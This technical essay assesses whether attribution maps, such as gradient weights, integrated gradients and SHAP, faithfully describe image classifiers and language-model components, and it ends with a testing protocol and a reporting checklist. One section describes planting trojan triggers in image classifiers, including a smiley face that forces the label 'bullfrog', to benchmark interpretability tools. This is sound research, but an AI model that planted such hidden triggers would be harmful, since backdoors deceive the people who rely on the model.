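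That is a good objection to how people read the maps, but it doesn't show that the weights are unfaithful. The evidence that the networks ignore the null block is that blacking it out didn't change their labels, but a score can change a lot without changing the label. Occlusion, which covers one patch at a time and records how the score changes, also marked the null block, so covering part of that block must have changed the score.

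High accuracy doesn't determine how a network responds to new ink in the null block either. Srinivas and colleagues point out that even the best possible classifier is undefined on images that can't occur, and no BlockMNIST image has digit strokes in both blocks. Two networks with 99.99% accuracy could respond to strokes in the null block in completely different ways, and their weight maps should then differ. A direct test would be to draw faint strokes there and compare the change in score with the change predicted from the weights.

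Multiplying by the pixel values fixes the ten-coordinate example, where every coordinate except x_3 is 0, but not BlockMNIST, where the null block contains ink. Shah and colleagues found leakage with occlusion, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, guided backpropagation and layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). When the digit was always on top, the maps generally marked only the digit, although LRP still marked the square on a ResNet.

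Switching to integrated gradients also makes it harder to predict how the score changes when a pixel changes slightly, which the plain weights do show. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022) shows that, without further assumptions about the classifier, a method can't beat random guessing at this prediction if its contributions add up to the change in score and are linear in the classifier. Integrated gradients meets both conditions. A positive contribution, for example, doesn't imply that increasing the feature would raise the score.

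### Attempts to remove leakage

Another group later treated leakage as a fault in the classifier. In *Regulating Model Reliance on Non-Robust Features by Smoothing Input Marginal Density*, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) measured it with integrated gradients. For each image, they squared the contributions in the null block, summed them and took the square root, then averaged the results over images. They argue that this average would ideally be zero.

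| Training on BlockMNIST | Leakage | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.657 | 99.12% |
| Smooth units instead of ReLUs | 3.533 | 98.52% |
| Penalty on curvature | 4.258 | 98.48% |
| Penalty on the size of the gradient | 3.461 | 94.56% |
| Adversarial, one-step attacks | 3.324 | 99.02% |
| Adversarial, multi-step attacks | 2.313 | 98.97% |
| Yang and colleagues' penalty | 2.259 | 93.05% |

Smooth units made little difference to leakage, so the abrupt switching of ReLUs doesn't seem to be its main cause. Multi-step adversarial training reduced leakage by a useful 37%, but the separation was still far less clean than in Shah and colleagues' pictures. Some methods that made networks harder to attack barely reduced leakage.

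The best figure in the table is less impressive than it looks. Yang and colleagues penalise the slope of

log(exp(S_0) + exp(S_1) + … + exp(S_9))

which is the average of the class scores' gradients, with each class counted in proportion to its probability. A network can reduce this average by subtracting the same function from every class score, which leaves all its probabilities unchanged. If the leakage measure uses single class scores, as their definitions suggest, it could fall without any change in how the network classifies images. The measure also halves if all the scores halve. It would be more convincing to measure leakage in the difference between two scores, as a share of that difference's total contributions.

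Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors*, tried to repair a trained network by editing selected layers so that an image with the square produced the same internal features as a copy without it. With one such pair of images, leakage fell from 3.597 to 2.417 and accuracy from 99.17% to 99.03%. Ordinary fine-tuning with 20 cleaned images reduced leakage only to 2.929. The edit makes the network treat the square like a blank block, so it may not change how the network responds to digit strokes there, which is what the weights seem to have reflected.

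### Planted triggers

A tester can also train a network to use a chosen feature, so that the right answer is known. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, gave networks trojans, which are hidden rules that link a trigger to a wrong label. For some trojans, they pasted a small picture into one in every 3,000 training photographs and changed the label. A pasted smiley face, for example, made the network answer "bullfrog" for 95.8% of new photographs. The four triggers of this type worked between 92% and 98% of the time, so the network almost certainly used them.

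Casper and colleagues then ran 16 attribution methods on two networks with trojans, a ResNet-50 and a VGG-19, using photographs that contained a trigger. They measured the correlation between each map and the area the trigger covered. Most of the methods did little or no better than an edge detector, which doesn't use the network. This was an easy version of the task, because in practice someone looking for a hidden rule wouldn't have images that contain the trigger.

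The result depends on how the maps are scored. When Casper scored the 16 methods by the average absolute difference between the map and the trigger's area, most beat the edge detector most of the time, but only occlusion consistently beat a blank map.

A map can score worse than a blank one and still locate the trigger, because the score heavily penalises faint speckle. The trigger was 64 by 64 pixels in a 224 by 224 image, or about 8% of the area, so a blank map has an average error of 0.082. A map that marks the whole trigger with 1 and everything else with 0.1 shows clearly where the trigger is, but its average error is 0.092. The edge detector is a more useful control here, together with a check on whether the highest-ranked pixels fall inside the trigger.

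The area of a trigger also only approximates the right answer. A network may recognise the smiley face by its eyes alone, and a faithful map would then leave out the rest. Tests with synthetic images have the same problem unless the tester checks what the network learned. Yang and colleagues give an example of such a check, using photographs of skin lesions in which some benign lesions had coloured patches beside them. A network was 87.5% accurate on images with the patches and 61.5% accurate on images without them, so it clearly relied on the patches.

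A planted trigger would be easy to try on MNIST. We could add a white square to one corner of a few hundred training digits and label them all 7. If the trained classifier labels nearly all new digits as 7 when the square is added, a map of the evidence for 7 should highlight the square. Plain weights might fail this test for a harmless reason. The score for 7 may be saturated once the square is fully white, so the weights there could be close to zero. On a digit without the square, the same corner could have large weights, because adding ink there would raise the score. Testers should therefore try the trigger at several brightnesses and compare the weights with the actual changes in score.

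### Scrambling the network

We can run a simpler test without knowing the right pixels. If a map describes what a network has learned, it should change when the learning is destroyed. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, made a new map of the same image and compared it with the original. In one version, they started at the output layer and worked down until the whole network was random. In another, they randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained. In their shuffled-label test, they instead trained a network on the wrong labels.

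The comparison used rank correlation, which is 1 when two maps rank the pixels in the same order and around 0 when the orders are unrelated. Plain gradient maps changed substantially, so they passed the test. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed in any network or dataset, including MNIST, so they can't show much about what the network learned in training.

For gradient times input and integrated gradients, the result depended on whether the signs were kept. When the signs were ignored, the maps changed little, and on MNIST the rank correlation for integrated gradients stayed close to 1. When the signs were kept, the correlation dropped to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

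#### The dispute over similarity

Sundararajan and Taly objected to an earlier version of this work that had ignored the signs. In *A Note About* (2018), they re-examined integrated gradients on MNIST and argued that the high correlation came from how the researchers had measured it. Nearly 80% of the pixels in a typical MNIST image are black and contribute exactly zero with a black baseline, so any two of these maps agree on most of the image regardless of the network.

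The size of this effect is easy to work out. Suppose that a fraction p of the pixels are zero in both maps, and that the other values are positive and unrelated. For a large number of pixels, the rank correlation is then

3p / (3p + (1 − p)²)

This gives 0.86 when half the pixels are zero and 0.98 when 80% are. We would therefore expect a correlation of 0.98 on MNIST from two maps that share only the background.

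Sundararajan and Taly repeated the test on 50 MNIST images with three ways of comparing the maps.

| Comparison | Rank correlation after scrambling |
|---|---|
| All pixels, signs ignored | Nearly 1 |
| Inked pixels only, signs ignored | About 0.4 |
| All pixels, signs kept | About 0 |

The 0.4 correlation doesn't show that anything learned survived. Both maps include the same pixel values as a factor, so brighter pixels tend to have larger contributions in both. When Sundararajan and Taly multiplied the pixel values by random numbers, the resulting maps had an average correlation of 0.424.

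The two groups now largely agree on the numbers, since Adebayo and colleagues' full paper also reports that the correlation vanishes when the signs are kept, but they disagree about what people see in the maps. Adebayo and colleagues warn that a viewer could easily mistake a scrambled network's map for a real one, because both show the outline of the digit. Sundararajan and Taly blame the display and recommend separate colours for positive and negative contributions. In their pictures, the trained network's map marks whole strokes, while the scrambled network's map breaks them up. They also note that the contributions add up to almost zero after scrambling, which a viewer can't see if the software rescales each map to full brightness.

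Sundararajan and Taly are right about the correlation, but their remedy helps only people who know to look at the colours instead of the shape. They claim only that this test didn't show integrated gradients to be untrustworthy. Sarpong and Commey make a more general version of this argument, tracing many reported failures of attribution methods to choices such as the baseline, which here was black.

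*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the test with other settings. Every method that leaves backpropagation unmodified was sensitive to scrambling. For integrated gradients on a photograph classifier, the rank correlation fell close to zero once the last layer was random. The results also depended on how the random parameters were chosen. Adebayo and colleagues' original MNIST test used very small random numbers (standard deviation 0.01), while the 2021 study used Xavier initialisation, which adjusts their size to the width of each layer. Reports of this test should therefore state the random distribution as well as the similarity measure.

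#### What passing proves

A map that passes the test depends on the network's parameters, but it may still mark the wrong pixels. Turning every correct gradient map upside down doesn't change the rank correlations between the maps before and after scrambling, so the upside-down maps pass too. Plain gradients pass the test and still mark the null block in BlockMNIST. A suppressor pixel, which carries no evidence about the digit, can also have a large weight that disappears when the network is scrambled.

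Failing the test is more informative than passing it, but a correct map can also stay the same in places. For example, if a program crops the border of every image before the network receives it, a correct map is blank at the border both before and after scrambling. These shared zeros raise the correlation between the two maps, as the black pixels in MNIST do, so it is better to leave them out of the comparison.

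To learn how similar the maps of two working networks should be, we can also train a second network from a different random start and compare its maps with the first network's. If these maps are no more alike than those of a trained and a scrambled network, the test has shown that the maps change with the parameters, but not that they capture anything the two trained networks have in common.

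## Deciding whether the weights can support further analysis

Researchers usually go on to analyze weight maps further, such as by averaging the maps for each digit, grouping similar maps to look for shortcuts, or applying the same linear approximation to parts of a larger network. These analyses depend on different properties of the weights, so a map that is good enough for one can be misleading for another.

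### Averaging the maps for each digit

The average of the weight maps for all 3s shows how much the score would change, on average, if we made the same tiny edit to every 3. This only works if all the maps use the same scale. Maps computed from probabilities don't, because the slopes of the probabilities shrink when the classifier is confident. Rescaling each map to full brightness also removes the shared scale, because a map with tiny weights then counts as much as one with large weights.

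Averaging a pixel's weights across images can hide its effect when the weights have different signs. Suppose a pixel has a weight of 2 on half of the 3s and −2 on the other half. Its average weight is 0, which correctly describes the average effect of brightening it but wrongly suggests that the pixel doesn't matter. Averaging the absolute values gives 2, but also prevents random speckle from cancelling out. Publishing the signed average with the standard deviation of the weights is safer.

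A correct average can also fail to describe any of the images. In the three-pixel classifier, the weights are (0, 0, −3) for the full stroke and (4, 4, −3) for the faint stroke, so their average is (2, 2, −3). When a stroke pixel is brightened slightly, the score changes at a rate of 0 for the full stroke and 4 for the faint stroke, not 2 for either.

Contributions depend on the baseline too. For a linear classifier, a pixel's average contribution over all the 3s is

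weight × (pixel's average value in the 3s − baseline value)

With a blank baseline, the average map tends to look like a 3. If the baseline is the average 3, every average contribution is zero, however good the classifier is.

### Clustering maps to find shortcuts

A classifier can reach the same label in several ways. If some of the training 7s have a white square in the corner, the classifier might label those images by the square and the rest by their strokes. Clustering groups similar maps, so a person can look at a few groups instead of thousands of maps. Researchers have found real shortcuts this way, including a photograph classifier's partial reliance on a copyright tag in the corner to recognise horses.

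Clustering doesn't require every weight to be accurate, because a group only suggests where to look for a shortcut. If erasing the square from the images in a group makes their scores for 7 drop sharply, the classifier uses that shortcut, even if the maps were rough. But the groups need to reflect the classifier and not just the images. Contribution maps of slanted 7s resemble one another because the digits have ink in the same places. Clustering the images themselves and clustering maps from a scrambled network are both useful controls. A group that also appears in either control is weak evidence of a shortcut.

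The maps also need to be stable, but a ReLU network's pixel weights can change abruptly between neighbouring linear regions. Sarpong and Commey cite studies in which researchers altered images almost imperceptibly and could change the map almost however they liked, while the prediction stayed nearly the same. Even without such deliberate changes, two nearly identical 7s could end up in different groups. To check for this, the tester can add slight noise to each image and see whether its map moves less than the typical distance between groups.

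Finding no suspicious group doesn't show that there is no shortcut, since saturation can hide a square that the classifier uses.

### Tracing computation inside larger networks

Researchers also linearise parts of language models to find which earlier components produce a later result. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Its attention layers move information between tokens, and its MLP layers work like small networks with one hidden layer. The gradient through an MLP layer gives each of its inputs a weight, just as the gradient of a class score gives each pixel a weight.

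Researchers usually want to know what would happen without a given component. Removing a component, known as ablation, is a large change, so the weights have to be accurate over all of it.

#### Linearised MLP layers

Tests on two small language models, with one and two layers, show how much this accuracy can vary. The researchers studied features found by a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that represents a model's internal activity with thousands of features, few of them active at once. They used gradients to predict which tokens would activate a feature. One feature seemed to respond only to an opening bracket followed by a quotation mark. The linearised layer predicted that it would also respond to a certain Hindi character, and it did, though less strongly. This response was not apparent from the texts that activated the feature most.

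The approximation worked less well for a feature that responds to the end of words such as "doesn't". In one example, the approximation put attention's contribution at only 0.34, excluding the marker at the start of the text. But replacing attention's output with its output from another text changed the feature's value by 1.12. The researchers also added the gradient direction to the layer's input. This raised the feature's value by 6.1 when the text ended in "dont" but by only 2.9 when it ended in "testing". A linear layer would have given the same increase both times.

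The weights were much more consistent on examples where the feature was active. For a feature in the two-layer model, the researchers compared gradients at 48 examples using cosine similarity, which is 1 for gradients in the same direction and 0 for unrelated ones. The average similarity was 0.70 among the 24 examples with the highest feature values, 0.31 among the other 24, and 0.11 between the two groups. It therefore seems reasonable to average the weights over active examples, but averaging over all examples would mix directions with little in common.

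They also tested how to handle the layers that normalise a model's internal values. Treating the normalising factor as a fixed number made attributions match ablations better for some features but eliminated the match entirely for another. There is no safe default, so researchers have to check the choice against ablations each time.

#### Do gradients match ablations?

Researchers who use these methods disagree about how serious the errors are. Some find that gradients, especially when averaged along a path, give almost the same results as actual ablations. Others worry about saturated softmax functions, which set how much information attention takes from each token.

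Suppose two tokens have attention scores of 10 and 0. The first token gets 99.995% of the attention, and the slope of its share with respect to its score is only 0.000045. The gradient predicts that lowering the score from 10 to 0 would reduce the share by about 0.0005, but it actually falls by 0.5. This failure matters because a model's most reliable choices may be the ones that saturate. How often it happens in large language models is unclear.

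Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, used a linear approximation to choose components and then tested their choice with ablations on the original model. They replaced each nonlinear step with a linear one that gives the same output for the current text. For example, part of each MLP layer computes x·σ(x), where

σ(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

and they treated σ(x) as a fixed number. The slope is then σ(x), which is also the average slope of the original function between 0 and x. For this one step, freezing σ(x) therefore gives the same result as integrated gradients with a zero baseline, without the need for several points along a path. They also froze the attention shares. This avoids the softmax problem, but it leaves out any effect that a component has on where attention goes.

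One study tested the attribution method on subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, a language model from Meta. It ranked individual neurons in the MLP layers, kept the top ones, set the rest to their average activations, and measured how much of the model's preference for the right verb remained. It then ablated only the top neurons. Keeping about 200 neurons preserved nearly all of the preference, and ablating them removed nearly all of it. This is good evidence about the neurons as a set, but it doesn't show that each neuron's attribution is accurate.

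In a second test, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The method selected 257 neurons, and Arora and colleagues picked out 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups. Scaling a group's activations changed the model's top answer for every group except the one for the general idea of a state. A group with high attributions and a sensible description may therefore have little effect when someone changes it.

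#### SHAP on language-model features

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026) compared attributions with the effects of real edits. They trained a linear classifier, called a probe, to tell positive from negative film reviews using sparse autoencoder features from GPT-2 Small, a 2019 language model. They increased each of 116 features in turn and measured how this changed the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" as the next word.

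| Attribution for the linear probe | Correlation with the size of the effect | Correlation with its direction |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input | 0.256 | −0.054 |
| Plain probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |

Only 0.256 and 0.410 were statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. The three methods in the first row give identical results for a linear probe. (This probably explains why the paper counts four of eight tests as significant in one place and two of four in another.)

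The formula for average contributions helps explain why the first row fails on direction. Xie and Al-Moubayed averaged the contributions over 2,000 reviews, using the average of 100 other reviews from the same collection as the baseline. Each feature's average contribution is therefore its weight times the difference between two estimates of the same average. The sign of that difference is mostly chance, so we would expect a correlation near zero even if the probe's weights were perfect. The size is still somewhat informative, because features that vary more tend to have larger differences. Those features may also have received larger edits, since the edits were scaled to each feature's typical activation. This could account for part of the 0.256.

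Xie and Al-Moubayed conclude that averaging loses information about direction, and their results for individual reviews support this. Among active features, contributions computed for a single review had a direction correlation of 0.144 with the effects of ablation, compared with −0.311 for the averaged contributions. But 0.144 is low, and a different baseline might have preserved more information about direction in the average.

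The attributions also describe the probe, while the edits test the language model. SHAP is exact for the linear probe, so its low correlations don't show that its attributions are wrong for the probe. The probe may rely on features that the language model doesn't use when choosing between "wonderful" and "awful".

Xie and Al-Moubayed also used a small neural network as the probe, so that the three methods could give different results. The methods' importance rankings correlated with one another at 0.42 to 0.80, but none correlated above 0.28 with the size of the real effects, and none significantly predicted their direction. Maps that agree may share the same mistake, so their agreement can't replace an actual edit.

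### A protocol for testing the weights

The tests are easier to interpret in an order that puts cheap checks first and runs each test after the ones that could explain its failure. For pixel weights on MNIST, a reasonable order is:

1. State the claim as a prediction. It should name the output, the images, the edits and the largest acceptable error. "The network looks at the left side" fails because no result could contradict it. A better claim is that erasing a stroke-sized patch on the left of an 8 changes the score for 3 minus the score for 8 by the predicted amount, to within 0.5.

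2. Check that the weights and the constant reproduce the score. For a ReLU network, compute the constant from the biases, because defining it as whatever is left over makes the check pass automatically. Also brighten a few pixels slightly to confirm their individual weights. A mismatch usually means a bug, such as using pixel values from before preprocessing. Fix it before going further.

3. Run the error curve, which compares predicted and actual changes as the edit grows. If the error passes the limit partway, restrict the claim to smaller edits, or try the difference between two scores if the claim was about a single score. If neither helps, the local weights are unsuitable for this purpose, and the tester should move to one of the alternatives below.

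4. Compare deletion with simple rankings, including random order, ink alone and the difference between the average digits. If a simple ranking does as well as the map, check how the test handles signs and blank pixels, then repeat it with patches. If the map still has no advantage, drop any claim about which pixels matter most. Weights that passed the error curve can still predict the effects of those edits.

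5. Randomise the network and compare the signed maps, leaving out pixels that are zero in both. If the maps are still similar, something other than the network's training is probably producing the picture. In a contribution map, this is often the image itself, so repeat the test with plain weights.

6. Try a planted task, such as the white corner square, and confirm that the trained network uses it. If the map misses the square, try fainter squares and a path average. Also make maps for a network trained without the square. If both networks' maps mark the corner equally strongly, the mark may come from leftover starting weights and isn't evidence of a shortcut.

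7. Retrain with new seeds, which set the random starting values. This step is unnecessary if the claim concerns only one network. If the maps differ greatly between seeds, add up the weights in small patches, to remove the effect of redundant neighbours, and compare again. If the patch maps differ too, limit the claim to the network tested.

Stating the claim doesn't establish anything by itself. Each of the other steps supports a different conclusion.

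| Passed test | Claim it permits | Claim it does not permit |
|---|---|---|
| Weights and constant reproduce the score | The linear function gives the right score at this image | It predicts the effects of large edits |
| Error curve | Edits of this kind and size change the output by about the predicted amount | Other edits do too |
| Deletion against simple rankings | The ranking finds influential pixels better than the simple rankings do | Low-ranked pixels don't matter |
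| Randomised network | The map depends on what the network learned | The map marks the right pixels |
| Planted task | The method can find this kind of cue in this kind of network | The original network has no other shortcuts |
| New seeds | Networks trained this way tend to show the same pattern | Every good digit classifier uses it |

Averaging weights to predict the effect of an edit requires the error curve. It also requires new seeds if the average is meant to describe how networks in general classify 3s. Clustering requires the randomisation test and the planted task, but the error curve can be poor if the tester confirms each suspected shortcut with an edit. For tracing, the error curve should use the same ablations as the analysis.

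Passing every test still wouldn't show that a highly weighted pixel carries evidence about the digit, because it could be a suppressor pixel.

### What to do when the weights fail

#### Path averages and groups of pixels

If the weights fail because of saturation, the obvious remedy is to average them along a path from a baseline image to the original. To study one particular edit, the edited image can be the baseline. But running the classifier on the edited image already gives the total change in score, so the path only helps to divide that change among the pixels, and each new edit needs a new path.

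Summing the weights over groups of pixels is a better remedy for speckle, because the sum doesn't depend on how weight is arbitrarily divided between identical neighbours. For a 4 by 4 patch, the sum is the rate at which the score changes when all 16 pixels brighten by the same amount.

Large patches create the opposite problem. If a patch contains a stroke pixel with weight 4 and a gap pixel with weight −3, their sum of 1 hides both effects. Filling a blank 4 by 4 patch with ink is also a much larger edit than changing one pixel, so the tester needs to compute the error curve again.

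#### Sparse linear explanations

Another option is to fit a simple linear function over a wider neighbourhood and report its error. Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026) do this with two conditions. The function may use at most k features, and it must give exactly the classifier's output for the input being explained. Each feature has the value 1 or −1, and the outputs lie between −1 and 1. To make a neighbour z, they flip each feature at random with a fixed probability. They then look for the weights w that minimise

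fidelity error = average of (w·z − f(z))² / 4

A user might care more about a different question: if another input gets the same value from the explanation, will the classifier treat it the same way? They call the average squared difference in output between such inputs and the original, again divided by 4, the relevance error. When the outputs are labels of 1 and −1, it is the share of these inputs that get a different label. Finding the explanation with the lowest relevance error is extremely hard for neural networks, but they prove that

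relevance error ≤ (1 + exp(−σ))^k × fidelity error

where a larger σ means fewer flips. With σ = 1, each feature flips 27% of the time, and for five features the multiplier is 4.79.

They tested the method on small neural networks trained on 16 tabular datasets, with ten inputs from each. LIME isn't required to match the classifier's output at the original input, and it didn't in any of the 160 cases. The average gap per dataset ranged from 0.03 to 0.78. LIME often had a lower fidelity error than the method because it had one fewer condition to meet, but its relevance error was typically 1.3 times the method's.

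The three-pixel classifier shows the same trade-off. LIME's best fit for the full stroke was 1 + 2·z_a + 2·z_b, which gives the original image a score of 5 when the true score is 4. If we require the fit to be exact for that image, the best function becomes 4/3 + (4/3)·z_a + (4/3)·z_b, but its mean squared error over all the blanked versions rises from 1 to 1.33.

Koriche and colleagues did not test images, and single MNIST pixels would be a poor choice of feature. Flipping 27% of 784 pixels changes about 211 of them, more than the 150 or so that have ink in an average digit. A 7 by 7 grid of patches, each either visible or covered, would be more sensible. It has 49 features, and their exact solver found the best fit in every case with up to 69 features. Many of the covered digits would still look strange, so a low reported error would apply only to digits covered this way.

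#### Models with readable weights

A more drastic solution is to train a classifier whose weights people can read directly. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, used a layer that multiplies pairs of weighted sums and has no ReLU units. Without biases, a class score is then exactly

S(x) = λ_1·(v_1·x)² + λ_2·(v_2·x)² + …

Each v is a fixed pattern the size of the image, and λ measures how strongly the pattern counts for the class (if positive) or against it (if negative). One can compute the patterns from the network's weights without running the network on any images.

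The formula makes several problems with weight maps much simpler. The pixel weights at an image x are

w = 2·λ_1·(v_1·x)·v_1 + 2·λ_2·(v_2·x)·v_2 + …

These weights are linear in x, so the average weight map of all the 3s is the weight map of the average 3. For an edit d, the error of the local linear approximation is exactly

λ_1·(v_1·d)² + λ_2·(v_2·d)² + …

which doesn't depend on x. An edit that adds the same ink in the same place has the same error for every digit, and one calculation replaces the whole error curve. For example, suppose the score is (x_1 − x_2)². At (0.9, 0.2), the weights are 1.4 and −1.4. Raising x_2 by 0.3 should lower the score by 0.42, but it actually falls by 0.33. The error is 0.09, and it would be 0.09 at any other starting image.

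On MNIST, the strongest pattern for each digit usually marked a characteristic stroke or resembled a typical example. For a 5, the first two patterns detected the top bar in different positions. Keeping only a few patterns per digit barely reduced accuracy. The top patterns were similar across training runs, with cosine similarities of 0.8 to 0.9.

Pearce and colleagues also tried a task with a known answer. The label was "true" if an image resembled a particular 1 or its negative, and "false" otherwise. Their network's weights contained one dominant pattern, which matched the target image. Other researchers had worked out the rule from an ordinary network only by combining several methods, the original dataset and a hint. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Pearce and colleagues had to train a bilinear network for their method, which doesn't work on the ordinary one.

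Readable weights can still look strange. When Pearce and colleagues trained a network without added noise, its patterns put weight on isolated pixels near the edge of the image. They built a mask using only edge pixels that have ink in fewer than 1% of images, and the network misclassified many digits when they added the mask. The strange weights therefore showed a real weakness of the network, not a fault in the map. Training with noisy images made the patterns look more like digits, and accuracy ranged from 97.2% to 98.1% depending on the amount of noise.

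That accuracy is below the 99.5% or more that many convolutional networks reach. A bilinear network is also a different classifier, so reading its weights doesn't explain a network already in use. It is a good option when the analyst can choose the model.

### What to publish

Sarpong and Commey's ten-item checklist covers most of what another researcher would need to repeat the analysis. Here is how it could apply to pixel weights for 3s and 8s.

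| Item | What to report |
|---|---|
| Model and output | The network, its training data, and the score for 3 minus the score for 8 |
| Features and display | Single pixels or patches, and whether the maps keep their signs and share one colour scale |
| Baseline | None for plain weights, or the image that represents a blank page after preprocessing |
| Meaning of absence | What replaces erased ink, and what fills a blank gap |
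| Path or sampling | The path and the number of steps, if the method uses them |
| Mathematical properties | For example, whether the contributions add up to the change in score |
| Approximation | Number of images, random seeds, and uncertainty |
| Sanity checks | The randomisation result, including the random distribution and the similarity measure |
| Faithfulness and stability | The error curve, and how much slight noise changes the map |
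| Known problems | Saturation, suppressor pixels, redundant neighbours and blank pixels |

The checklist is also useful when two maps disagree. Sarpong and Commey advise checking that both methods explain the same output, use the same features and baseline, and have small approximation errors before treating the disagreement as real.

The checklist is weaker on evidence. It calls for at least one measure of faithfulness but doesn't require a comparison with a ranking that ignores the classifier. One of Sarpong and Commey's sample reports gives an insertion area of 0.74 for a photograph classifier but omits the result for random order, so a reader can't tell whether 0.74 is good. A report on MNIST should also include the result for ink alone. Researchers should publish the claim and error limit they chose beforehand, as well as any tests the weights failed.
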